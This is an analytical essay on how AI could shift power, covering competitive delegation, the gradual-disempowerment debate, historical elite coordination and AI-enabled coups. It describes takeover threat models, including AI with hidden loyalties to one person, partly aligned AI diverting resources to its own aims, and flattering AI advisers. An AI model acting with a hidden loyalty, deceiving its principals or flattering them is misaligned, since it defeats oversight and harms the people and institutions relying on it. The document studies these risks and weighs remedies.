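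An assessor can help separate the effect of competition from that of better, cheaper technology by comparing organisations that do similar work under different amounts of competition, such as a tax office, which has no competitors, and a bank, which does. If both let AI approve routine claims at about the same time, the technology had probably become good and cheap enough. If the bank removes human approval years earlier, competition is a more likely reason, although the bank may also be freer to take risks. The timing of such changes within an industry can also help, as it does with cuts to safety testing, unless the companies had all just bought the same new product.

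A count of companies that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would include both a company that lets an agent sort its post and one that lets an agent dismiss staff. To judge how much decision-making a company has handed to AI, an assessor also needs to know which actions take effect without a person's approval, whether anyone can reverse them, and how often reviewers overrule the AI. A falling rate of overruling could mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking. Assessors can test this by inserting some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

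### Military decisions

Armed forces have a stronger reason than companies to delegate decisions to AI, because an enemy can set the pace of fighting. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, required autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials had to review and approve most new autonomous weapons, but the directive exempted some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against fast or large-scale attacks. It also let the deputy secretary waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

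Usefulness alone can explain the exemption, since a missile seconds from hitting a ship leaves no time for discussion, whether a person or a computer launched it. Rivalry could lead officials to use the waiver, because an opponent's new autonomous weapons are an obvious example of what they might call an urgent need.

Rivalry explains less of the delegation in military decision support, in which AI recommends a target and a person approves it. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that an Israeli intelligence officer had spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender marked as a target. He described his role as little more than a stamp of approval. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to examine targets independently. If the officer's account is accurate, human review had become cursory, but nothing suggests that Hamas had a comparable system for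 Israel to keep up with. A better explanation is that the military wanted more targets than its analysts could find by hand. An agreement between rivals to delegate less would not remove that pressure, which comes from the war itself and would exist even if only one side had AI.

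## Whether leaders themselves would lose control

A chief executive who lets AI make most of a company's decisions may still control the company. Rivalry can explain why leaders delegate, but it does not by itself show that they would end up as powerless as everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues make that argument mainly about states. They expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting them, and even for finding out what the law is. Officials might be unable to review AI decisions without using more AI. Elections could continue while high-level decisions became "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". In a more extreme scenario, governments come to see human decisions as a source of error or a security risk, and remove people from critical processes.

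Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if successfully controlled, don't take bribes, build independent power bases or disobey on grounds of conscience. A president therefore has reason to replace difficult officials with AI, and gains power at first by doing so. The argument that leaders would eventually lose control requires that president or a successor to lose this power later. Kulveit and colleagues explain this step much less fully than they explain how citizens lose influence.

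### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need. But he doubts that the people at the top would lose power too if AI is aligned. He thinks only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. Each could have a truthful, superintelligent assistant to warn them if their actions were leading to disaster, and would have a strong selfish reason to listen. Power would then be concentrated among a few people.

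He makes a similar argument about wealth. If AI does all the work, people lose their wages, but income still goes to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that.

Davidson also denies that handing over decisions is always a loss. Suppose a health minister wants to reduce deaths from infection, and an aligned AI system would choose better policies than she would. If she leaves the choice to the system, she makes fewer decisions but gets more of what she wants. She has lost control only if she can no longer change the aim or take back the decisions.

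He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his notes as very rough and doesn't show how he reached this figure. If the chance of the other two outcomes were 30%, his guess would imply a 3% chance that everyone loses power. A co-author of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper objected to ranking the danger against others in this way, because it only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering. A 3% chance would be high enough to meet that standard.

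Davidson also suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. A coup might be unstoppable by the time people noticed it, whereas gradual disempowerment would give them years to study what was happening and use AI to respond. This assumes people could still respond. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to predict and prevent protests, but that would weaken citizens much more than the leaders who command those forces.

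### Davidson's case for the other side

Davidson then tries to construct the best argument against his own view. He imagines AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned either. It gives its owner a competitive advantage while diverting most of the resources it handles to worthless aims of its own. He offers several reasons why elites might fail to stop this:

- The many people who would have to agree include officials whose job in a democracy is to check one another.
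- The selfish stakes are weak, because these people expect to live comfortably. What they lose is humanity's chance to make good use of the distant future.
- They adopt ideologies that deny the loss. Some come to believe that AI should inherit the future, and others say they don't care what happens in twenty years.
- They think their rivals have such terrible beliefs, or have done such terrible things, that they refuse deals that would benefit both sides. Davidson compares this with the conflicts between Israelis and Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine.

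It is more plausible that leaders would hold these ideologies because they have little personally at stake. An executive who expects another forty comfortable years risks little by holding a false belief, and so has less reason to examine it than someone who expects to die because of it.

Davidson finds the story coherent but unlikely. He expects power to become more concentrated, which would leave fewer people to persuade. He also thinks radical cultural change often happens because older generations die, and that this may stop if AI helps people live much longer. Someone replied that most old people lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with those who shape culture.

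He also doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long. Companies could have millions of AI systems work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If those systems were aligned well enough to help, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would help more. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be power-seeking AI, which most researchers already treat as a separate problem.

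The co-author answered that people may solve alignment and then not use the solution. If aligned systems perform much worse than others, competition could keep companies from adopting them. An example with two companies, both starting at 100, shows what this answer requires. Alder uses aligned AI and grows by 16% a year. Birch uses a less aligned system and grows by 20% a year, but its owners really control only a tenth of what it has.

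| After 20 years | Size of company | What its owners control |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1,946 | 1,946 |
| Birch | 3,834 | 383 |

Alder's owners control five times as much as Birch's, so they have no reason to copy Birch unless Birch's greater size lets it take their customers, outbid them for land and energy, or defeat them by force. How much they should worry depends on whether a small share of the world's wealth is safe to hold. Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's two lead authors, pointed out in reply to Davidson that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. An owner who relies on capital for everything therefore depends on that state for their safety.

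### Aligned with a leader or with an institution

Kulveit also thinks the argument holds under a common meaning of "aligned", in which AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He agrees that the argument would fail if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity would want after learning more and reflecting at length.

Aligned AI can serve a person or an institution, and the difference matters a great deal to leaders. Kulveit and his co-authors assume that an institution's AI will serve the institution rather than the people who nominally run it. Kulveit rejects Davidson's view that dozens of people control states and large companies, and says that the person in charge is often more of a servant to the organisation.

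Suppose Alder's chief executive wants to stop handing decisions to AI. Alder's own AI, which serves the company faithfully, reports to the board that the company would lose half its market if she did. The board dismisses her. The directors would have liked to support her, but they answer to investment funds, and the funds use AI to choose whichever directors will bring the highest returns. Her successor knows what happened and keeps delegating. Every AI system has done what its institution wanted, and none of these people could have stopped the delegation alone.

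The example works best for a company with many small shareholders. A founder who holds most of the votes could simply order Alder to stop, and savers could tell their funds to accept lower returns. Davidson's objection is therefore stronger for companies that one person controls.

Kulveit applies the same distinction to governments. If the US government's AI systems serve the state, he expects people to end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If the systems serve the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, which he expects the state and its citizens to resist.

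Davidson asked why AI would serve the state so completely that it disempowered the officials running it, and why those officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. He also asked why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. This is a good challenge to the idea that such a state would turn against its citizens, but AI could protect citizens well and still ignore ministers.

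In a reply to a different critic, David Duvenaud, another co-author, described a scenario that helps answer the question about changing goals. A government begins to use an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its constitution, the written principles it follows, to emphasise world peace, and others want it to put domestic interests first. They settle on a muddled mixture, which factions then compete to edit. The system ends up promoting the growth of one particular power structure, and everyone outside it is permanently marginalised. People can change the AI's goals throughout, but they disagree about what those goals should be. The scenario doesn't show that all leaders would lose power, since some might belong to the structure that wins.

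An obvious safeguard against a power grab is to make government AI loyal to the law instead of to the president. But this also creates AI that can serve an institution against its leaders' wishes. Whether leaders would lose control depends largely on who can change the AI's aims.

| The government's AI serves | Who can change its aims | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The president | The president | One person rules |
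| The state, under fixed aims | Nobody | Officials keep their titles but decide nothing |
| The state, under aims set by law | A majority of legislators | The AI influences how they vote |

The last arrangement lets leaders keep control collectively without giving it to any one of them. But it fails if legislators depend on the same AI to tell them whether its aims need changing.

AI developers may misjudge their own position too. A comment on Zvi's article about gradual disempowerment suggests that people close to AI development partly delude themselves about how much control they personally have, and about which "we" the AI will be aligned with. An engineer who says "our AI will do what we want" might use "we" to mean the company, the country or humanity, and these could want different things.

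### The example of the British monarchy

Kulveit uses the United Kingdom, where officials still do many things in the king's name, to show that formal power can become empty. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that began collecting customs around the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money, but the present king can't. Kulveit suggests that an AI-run economy could likewise collect income in people's names while giving them little say over how it is used.

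Mises Wire, a publication of a libertarian institute, describes medieval kings who personally judged cases and led military campaigns. Kings later delegated this work to judges, generals and ministers.

But one commenter objected that kings did not lose power smoothly and subtly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne with tighter limits on his power, and James II lost it again when he defied Parliament. After the American and French revolutions, British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power peacefully, having seen that the alternative was revolution. By analogy, AI would overthrow some governments by force and the rest would then surrender, which is much closer to an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

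Blockmans's *Limitations to Monarchical Power* (2004) gives this objection some support. He writes that until the seventeenth century, England probably had western Europe's worst record of violent attacks on kings and those around them, while the old German Empire had no physical assaults on kings or princes. Since the Empire's emperors were hardly absolute rulers, such attacks can't be the only thing that limits a monarch's power.

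The monarchy's loss of power to Parliament is weak evidence that everyone at the top could lose power without any person or AI trying to take it. Parliament wanted the king's power and took it, whereas AI that only follows instructions would have no such ambition. Who gained the power matters more than how violent the process was, because losing power to other people is a transfer or further concentration of power, while losing it to AI that wants it is an AI takeover.

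The later history of the monarchy is a better parallel. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. The monarch still has the legal power to refuse, but using it now would cause a crisis. Similarly, if a minister approved every AI recommendation for twenty years, officials might treat her first refusal as a mistake to correct.

Another commenter argued that kings lost power because their job changed. Medieval lords needed someone whose rulings they would all accept, and they could remove a king who became too unpopular. Once kings could rule without the lords, this reason for having a king disappeared. If that is right, leaders in an AI-run economy would be safest while the owners of competing systems still needed someone to settle their disputes.

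Kings may also have given up some power because writers persuaded them. The commenter who stressed the violence added that most of the best writers were commoners, and that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he was hostile to the court. If AI produced the most engaging culture, it might similarly persuade leaders to give power to AI. But the commenter thought Voltaire succeeded partly because few royalists were as witty. AI could supply wit to every side, so even if only 1% of AI-written material favoured human control, that 1% might be about as entertaining as the rest.

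The aristocracy may be a closer comparison than the monarchy. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett observed that aristocrats lost influence because of the industrial revolution. Suppose landowners hold 100 units of wealth and everyone else holds 100. If the landowners' wealth stays the same while everyone else's grows to 1,900, the landowners' share falls from 50% to 5%, although nobody has taken anything from them. Barnett used the aristocrats' decline to ask whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. Today's elites would probably find that less reassuring than an impartial observer would. As with the monarchy, however, the power that aristocrats lost went to other people.

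### Trading later control for power now

Leaders might also give up control knowingly. The co-author who discussed the cost of alignment suggested that a leader could accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI took over and did as it pleased.

Suppose a leader who refuses this deal gets 1 unit of power a year for ever. A leader who accepts gets 1 + *g* a year for 100 years and then nothing. With a discount factor of δ per year, accepting is better when

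(1 + *g*)(1 − δ¹⁰⁰) > 1, which simplifies to δ¹⁰⁰ < *g*/(1 + *g*).

| Extra power for 100 years | The leader accepts if each year's delay reduces the value of power by more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 4.5% |

These levels of impatience are common. A 60-year-old's chance of dying within a year is already around 1%, so a 60-year-old who cared only about personal power would give up the distant future to double that power now. Davidson expects people to become more cautious once they can expect very long and pleasant lives, which would move δ closer to 1.

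Even a patient leader may have to follow less patient rivals. The co-author argued that when some people take such deals, others need power in the short term to remain "solvent" in the long term. Suppose a leader discounts the value of power by only 0.1% a year. If everyone refuses the deal, refusing is worth 1,000 to this leader. Being the only one to accept would double their power for a century, but is worth only 190.

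Now suppose that all the rivals accept, and that anyone who refuses loses 5% of their remaining power each year. Refusing is then worth about 20. If the leader accepts too, nobody gains an advantage, so each keeps 1 unit a year for a century, which is worth about 95. The patient leader therefore accepts, although everyone would have been far better off if all had refused. Among patient leaders this is an assurance game, in which each prefers to refuse as long as the others do, but one impatient leader could lead the rest to accept if a single defector is enough to erode their power.

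The result depends on how quickly someone who refuses falls behind. If the loss were less than about 1% a year instead of 5%, the patient leader would still refuse. Davidson asks for concrete cases and some analysis of how strong the incentive to cause harm would be. He mentions heavy pollution and an end to food production as possible examples but doubts that the pressure towards either would be strong, and nobody in the exchange measured that pressure.

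He does consider a smaller trade, in which a group raises its relative status by 5% over twenty years but adds a 1% chance of catastrophe afterwards. If five equal groups all make this trade, none gains status over the others, and together they add a nearly 5% chance of catastrophe.

### Would good advice be enough?

Davidson assumes that leaders will want truthful AI and listen to it. One reply asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. A president who prefers loyal ministers to honest ones may well choose an AI adviser the same way. Davidson responded that AI advisers might well fail to warn people enough about a future much worse than the one they could have had, but that such a failure was less plausible if everyone was about to die or lose all power.

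His own notes describe how truthful advice could disappear from the market. People prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell it. Companies also stop offering systems that criticise the companies themselves, and eventually even their executives have no truthful adviser. He counters that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that this honesty may extend to other subjects. A company could also keep a truthful model for internal use. But the model's advice about the effects of delegating power would be hard to check, since those effects might take decades to appear.

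A leader's wishes may change too. Kulveit argues that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence people who are much richer. For example, he thinks anonymous social media accounts influence Elon Musk's opinions, although the people who run them have almost no economic power. Davidson replied that ideas that harm Musk have generally reduced his influence, and that people would own the AI systems producing culture. But those owners may care more about attention than about what their audience comes to believe. A leader persuaded that AI deserves to rule could give power away even if the advice they received was entirely truthful.

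Advice also doesn't remove a collective action problem. Duvenaud worries that if coordination is difficult, people may walk into a trap "with eyes wide open".

### What they disagree about

The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because they disagree partly about what to call the danger. In the discussion, Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned AI, though he saw this as a misalignment problem rather than a separate danger. The co-author replied that misalignment is a very weak condition to rely on, because current systems aren't aligned.

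Davidson and Kulveit and colleagues also count different things as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Davidson's point that leaders will fight to survive is a good reply to the absolute version but a weaker one to the relative version, because a leader could lose influence for decades without becoming any poorer.

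The largest remaining disagreement is about how hard it would be for leaders to agree. Davidson thinks it would be fairly easy, because there would be so few of them and they would deal with one another repeatedly. Duvenaud says his view depends mainly on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He accepts that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, since a truly aligned system would look for ways to help its owner avoid such problems. Zvi expects people to hand power even to aligned AI, and thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards.

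An assessor can check whether a leader is losing control by looking for occasions when the leader rejected advice that served the institution's interests, such as a recommendation to expand faster. If officials carried out the leader's decision and the leader stayed in office, the leader's formal power was still real. A leader who has never rejected such advice provides no such evidence. The assessor should also ask who can change the AI's instructions, and whether that person has any source of advice other than the AI.

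## Whether rivals inside a country can stop one of them taking over

A leader who keeps control of AI might use it against other elites in the same country, such as legislators, judges, generals and the heads of companies. Together they usually have far more power than the leader, but the leader could defeat almost any one of them acting alone. Their chances of stopping the leader depend on whether enough of them resist at the same time.

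### Wronging one group at a time

A ruler can often avoid united resistance by wronging one group and leaving the others alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem in which a ruler can take something from either of two groups and succeeds unless both resist.

An example with invented payoffs has the same structure. Suppose a president wants to seize Alder's data centres without legal authority, and Birch is the only other company strong enough to matter. If the president leaves both alone, each company gets 8 and the president gets 1. A successful seizure lowers Alder's payoff by 6 and raises the president's to 4. Resisting lowers a company's payoff by 1. If both resist, Alder keeps its data centres, and the president loses office and gets 0. Each cell shows Alder's payoff and then Birch's after the president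 attempts the seizure.

| Attempted seizure | Birch stands aside | Birch resists |
|---|---|---|
| Alder gives in | 2, 8 | 2, 7 |
| Alder resists | 1, 8 | 7, 7 |

Birch gets 8 by standing aside and 7 by resisting, whatever Alder does. Alder expects no help, so it gives in. The president gains 3, although the companies could have stopped the seizure by giving up 1 each.

Birch has a reason to help if it might be the next victim. Suppose that if Birch helps, later presidents leave both companies alone. If it stands aside, the companies never help each other again, and the president robs one of them in every later round. Let *r* be the chance that the victim in a given round is Birch. Birch then loses 6*r* per round on average, so it should pay 1 now to prevent this if

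6*r*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + 6*r*),

where δ is the discount factor.

| Chance that Birch is the victim in a given round | Discount factor at which Birch helps Alder |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.94 |

A president who can persuade Birch that it is safe will therefore face little resistance, even if Birch is fairly patient. Giving Birch some of Alder's business would also help the president.

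The companies must also agree on which acts call for resistance. Birch might accept a seizure in the name of national security, and Alder might regard a new tax as theft. Weingast argues that such differences make it hard for groups to coordinate without help. A constitution, a court ruling or a pact among elites can define violations in a way that everyone recognises. Suppose five groups share power, any four can stop the president, and each has an independent 80% chance of recognising a particular act as a violation. The chance that at least four recognise it is then 74%. This falls to 19% if the rule is so vague that each group's chance is only 50%, and rises to 98% if a clear rule raises each group's chance to 95%.

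Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to the officials who carry out a government's orders. An official might refuse to violate someone's rights if most colleagues would refuse too, but might obey if refusing alone. Well-known human rights laws help officials predict what their colleagues will do, but only if each official knows the law and knows that the others know it.

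A clear rule helps less if the facts are secret. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) models people who judge a government by their private experience. They struggle to make a credible threat of rebellion because nobody knows how many others are dissatisfied. If their information is unreliable, they sometimes rebel when they would have done better not to.

### When allies can restrain a ruler

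*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) starts from the fact that even a dictator seldom controls enough to govern alone. He promises allies a share of the benefits of power, but no higher authority can enforce the promise. If he breaks it, his allies can punish him only by replacing him, through a coup, a plot or another kind of rebellion.

Suppose anyone who wants to rule needs 60% of a country's power. A ruler who personally controls 20% recruits allies who hold another 40% and excludes everyone else. A challenger could combine the excluded 40% with half of the allies and reach 60% without the ruler. If ruling requires a fraction κ of all power and the ruler personally controls λ, the share of allies who must defect is

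ρ* = (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ).

| Ruler's own share of power | Share held by allies | Proportion of allies who must defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 35% | 25% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |

If the ruler controls more than 40%, nobody can assemble a ruling coalition without him. At 60% he no longer needs allies.

Each ally has to guess what the others will do. In Boix and Svolik's model, an ally who is just undecided expects the rebellion to fail with probability ρ*. Let *b* be what a loyal ally gets if the ruler survives, and *r* now be the punishment for joining a failed rebellion. Loyalty is worth ρ**b*, because the allies of a fallen ruler get nothing. Joining a challenger who offers θ is worth θ − ρ**r*. The ally therefore rebels only if

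θ > ρ*(*b* + *r*).

If *b* and *r* are both 1, a challenger must offer more than 0.8 when the ruler personally controls 10% of power, and more than 1.33 when he controls 30%. Harsher punishment also protects the ruler. If *r* were 3, the challenger would have to offer more than 1.6 even if the ruler controlled only 10%.

Allies also need to see whether the ruler is cheating them. Suppose the government's income is 1 in good years and 0 in bad years, half of all years are bad, and the ruler owes his allies 30% of the income. If he keeps the accounts secret, he can claim that a good year was bad. The allies must then consider rebelling whenever he reports a bad year, even if he is telling the truth. A council that reviews the accounts lets the allies punish only real cheating, which makes honesty more valuable to the ruler. The table gives the discount factor he needs to keep his promise.

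| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | With secret accounts | With a council |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0% | He never keeps it | He never keeps it |

The council makes it easier for the dictator to share power at every level except the last, but it can't replace the threat of rebellion. Boix and Svolik find this pattern in the Soviet Union. Until Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938, the Politburo, a small committee of Communist leaders, broadly followed its rules and made decisions collectively. The rules barely changed afterwards, but Stalin now made the important decisions with four to eight people he had picked, often at night and without written records.

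Rulers have reason to fear their allies. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* examines authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In the 303 cases where he could establish how the leader lost power, insiders removed 205 leaders, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

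These figures show who brought down the rulers who fell, but not how often insiders stop a ruler from gaining power. Many plotters want power for themselves, and a coup may replace one dictator with another. Insiders also pose little danger to a ruler who has already consolidated power. Svolik observes that a foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi and Stalin died of a stroke.

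He also argues that allies may wait too long to rebel because they are unsure they would succeed. They may tolerate a small power grab, and each successful grab leaves them weaker against the next. He expects few rulers to reach unchallengeable power this way, because they have to survive several such attempts.

### Four attempts to restrain one contender

Many English barons rebelled against King John in 1215 because of his defeat in France and his demands for money. They took London in May, and in June John agreed to Magna Carta. One clause let the barons choose 25 of their number to enforce it. Four of the 25 would take a complaint to the king, and if he did nothing within forty days, all 25 could lead the seizure of his castles and lands until he put things right. The barons could not harm him or his family.

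The charter set written limits on the king and gave the barons a way to report violations, but the only punishment it provided was close to civil war. The council of 25 also came from the king's opponents, so his supporters had little reason to trust its judgement. The rebels kept London as security, and John asked Pope Innocent III to annul the charter. The pope did so in August, and war followed within weeks. The rebels then offered the throne to Louis, the French king's son, who landed in 1216. John died that October, and the regents for his young son soon reissued the charter without the council.

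Weingast applies his model to England in 1688–89. In the early 1680s, most Tories supported Charles II when he acted against the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother James from inheriting the throne. When James became king, he set laws aside, appointed Catholic officers despite a legal ban and removed many Tories from local office. By threatening both parties, he gave them a reason to cooperate.

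In June 1688, seven prominent men from both parties invited James's Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, to intervene. William landed with an army in November. Several of James's officers deserted, and James fled in December. In February 1689, an assembly of Lords and Commons offered the crown to William and his wife Mary and presented them with a Declaration of Rights. The declaration denied that the crown could suspend laws, raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament then authorised military discipline for only short periods and limited the crown's permanent income, so later monarchs had to keep asking for its approval. Parliament could refuse, which was a much less destructive sanction than the one available to the barons in 1215.

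In Germany, conservatives around President Paul von Hindenburg persuaded him to make Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler's first cabinet contained only two other Nazis, and the conservatives expected to control him. After a fire at the parliament building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police arrested Communists, for whom conservatives had little sympathy.

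On 23 March, parliament voted on the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed two thirds of the votes cast and passed by 444 to 94. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. Nazi stormtroopers were present to intimidate deputies. All 81 Communist deputies were under arrest, in hiding or abroad, and 26 Social Democrats were also absent.

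At least 86 of the act's supporters would have had to vote against it to defeat it. The Catholic Centre Party, the largest party that voted with the Nazis, had only 73 deputies, so none of the Nazis' partners in the vote could have blocked the act alone. If the absent Communists and Social Democrats had voted against it, 15 changed votes would have been enough, and the Centre Party could have blocked it. The attack on one group had made the remaining groups less able to protect themselves. Defeating the act might not have stopped Hitler, because he could still ask Hindenburg for emergency decrees. But Hindenburg could also dismiss him, and the army would probably have obeyed Hindenburg.

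The conservatives soon lost their influence. Their leader in the cabinet, Alfred Hugenberg, resigned in June 1933, and in July the government banned every party except the Nazi Party. In June 1934, Hitler's men murdered his predecessor as chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher.

As Stalin's health declined, his colleagues in the Soviet leadership began to work together without him. Boix and Svolik report that a group of them held 39 formal meetings in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952, with regular procedures and clear responsibilities. When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria took charge of a ministry that combined the police and state security and had its own troops, and the other leaders knew he could use it against them.

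Nikita Khrushchev approached his colleagues privately, and they agreed to remove Beria. On 26 June, they denounced him at a meeting in the Kremlin, and army officers who had been waiting nearby arrested him. A secret court sentenced him to death that December. Much of what we know comes from the people who removed Beria, and they had reason to exaggerate both his ambitions and their own courage.

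The army gave the leaders a force that Beria did not control. But stopping him did not settle who would hold power. In 1957, several leaders tried to remove Khrushchev because they suspected him of planning to eliminate them. They failed, but insiders replaced him in 1964.

| Case | Shared line | Information | Means of force | Outside threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1215 | Written, but its enforcers came from one side | A procedure for complaints | Both sides had castles and troops | Pope backed the king, then French prince backed the rebels | Enforcement collapsed within months |
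| England, 1688–89 | Both parties opposed the king's use of power, then wrote limits | His main acts were public | Foreign army and deserting officers | Dutch invasion helped the opposition | Lasting limits on the crown |
| Germany, 1933 | None that conservatives would defend for the left | Repression was visible, but many misjudged Hitler | Army stood aside while stormtroopers intimidated opponents | Fear of communism weakened resistance | One man took control |
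| Soviet Union, 1953 | Unwritten fear of police power | Leaders met often and knew one another | Army against the police | Cold War rivalry, without direct intervention | Colleagues removed one contender |

All four cases had some kind of opposition to a single ruler, but opponents united only when they expected to be victims themselves. The successful opponents also had, or could call on, armed force that the person they were resisting did not control. A written rule was not enough in 1215, and the opponents in 1953 succeeded without one.

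We chose these cases for their clear mechanisms and good records, so they can't show how often rivals succeed. A quiet agreement that prevented anyone from seizing power might leave little trace. There are also too few cases to separate the causes. Even if each of the four factors in the table is reduced to yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four. We can't know whether the English parties would have won without William's army, or whether Beria would have attacked his colleagues if they had left him alone.

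### What AI changes

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three ways AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025 could weaken these checks. A leader could replace people with AI that obeys only the leader. AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while favouring someone else. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or developing weapons.

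In Boix and Svolik's model, whom a government's AI obeys matters more than how much AI the government uses, because AI loyal to the ruler adds to the ruler's own share of power. Suppose a president who personally controls 10% of power uses AI to replace soldiers and officials who control another 20%. If the AI obeys the president, the share of the remaining allies who must defect rises from 40% to 67%. If it obeys the law instead, the president's own share of power need not rise.

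Replacing people with AI also removes their chance to refuse orders. Svolik recounts how, in December 1989, the Romanian army stopped using force against the public, and soldiers executed Nicolae Ceaușescu shortly afterwards. An army of machines built to obey him would not have stopped. Dragu and Polborn describe officials who restrain a government because each expects the others to refuse an illegal order. These officials would have no influence if AI did their jobs.

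The economist Erturk argues that elites depend on the state to punish members of their own group who break ranks, but must also stop it from abusing its power. They can do both by obeying together when its threats serve them and refusing together when they don't, because a threat is harder to carry out when many people refuse. If AI can replace everyone who refuses, mass refusal loses most of its effect.

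Hidden loyalties would make it harder to tell whether resistance could succeed. In 1953, Beria's colleagues could judge roughly which troops would obey whom. Suppose a president appears to control 20% of power but really controls 35%. Opponents who recruited half of their potential allies would expect to win, but they would fail because they would need 80%. A chief executive could also gain power this way without holding public office, if systems his company sold to the army were secretly loyal to him.

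AI might make some allies less willing to help a usurper. Forethought points out that a successful ruler could replace even close supporters with AI. Suppose a general gets benefits worth 1 a year under the present system and a usurper promises him 3 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the present system is worth 10 to the general and the promise is worth 30 if the usurper keeps it. If the general expects AI to replace him after three years, the promise is worth only 8.1, so he should refuse. But this restrains a usurper only while he still needs the general. The general could also misjudge how long he will be needed, as the German conservatives did with their ally.

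Competition with other countries adds to the danger. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a foreign rival leads officials to buy military robots quickly. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, and developers train them to follow both him and the law without deciding which comes first. The foreign threat thus helps one person gain control, and the robots are trained without a clear limit on his power that opponents at home could unite around.

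### Remedies and who gains from them

Forethought proposes that AI developers share capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. Legislators, courts and other companies could then use AI to examine a president's plans or find security flaws before an attacker did. This could help them prevent a takeover, but they might also use AI to seek power themselves. The political scientist Paine describes a "threat-enhancing effect", in which sharing power makes the recipients better able to threaten the ruler.

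Access can be limited to certain uses. A legislature could get AI that is good at checking budgets and analysing military orders but can't launch cyberattacks. This would reduce the danger, but whoever decided what each group could use would gain power by doing so.

Another proposal is to buy military AI from several suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how much of the force a usurper needs to control. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of building in a hidden loyalty.

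| Usurper needs | Chance of danger with one supplier | Chance with three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Systems from most suppliers | 10% | 2.8% |
| Systems from any one supplier | 10% | 27% |

Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Three suppliers are therefore safer only if any two suppliers' systems can and will stop the third's. If all three suppliers build on the same underlying model, they may share a hidden loyalty, and the 2.8% figure would be much too low.

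Specialists could uncover such loyalties by auditing AI systems and the way their developers trained them. But if few systems are disloyal, most accusations could be false. Suppose 1% of systems have a hidden loyalty, and an audit detects 80% of those but wrongly accuses 5% of the others. An accused system has only a 14% chance of being disloyal. Rivals might ignore the warning, or a president might use it as an excuse to seize an innocent company. If a second audit with the same accuracy but independent errors also accuses the system, the chance rises to 72%. If a government chose all the auditors, a second audit would lose much of this benefit, and the government would gain access to every company's most valuable systems.

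AI that refuses illegal orders would preserve some of the protection that human officials now provide, and would build part of Weingast's shared line into the systems. Companies and governments would still have to decide which law prevails, and who interprets it, when a president and a court disagree. A system that always obeyed the president's lawyers would add little protection. If it always obeyed its developer instead, a private company would have a veto over the government.

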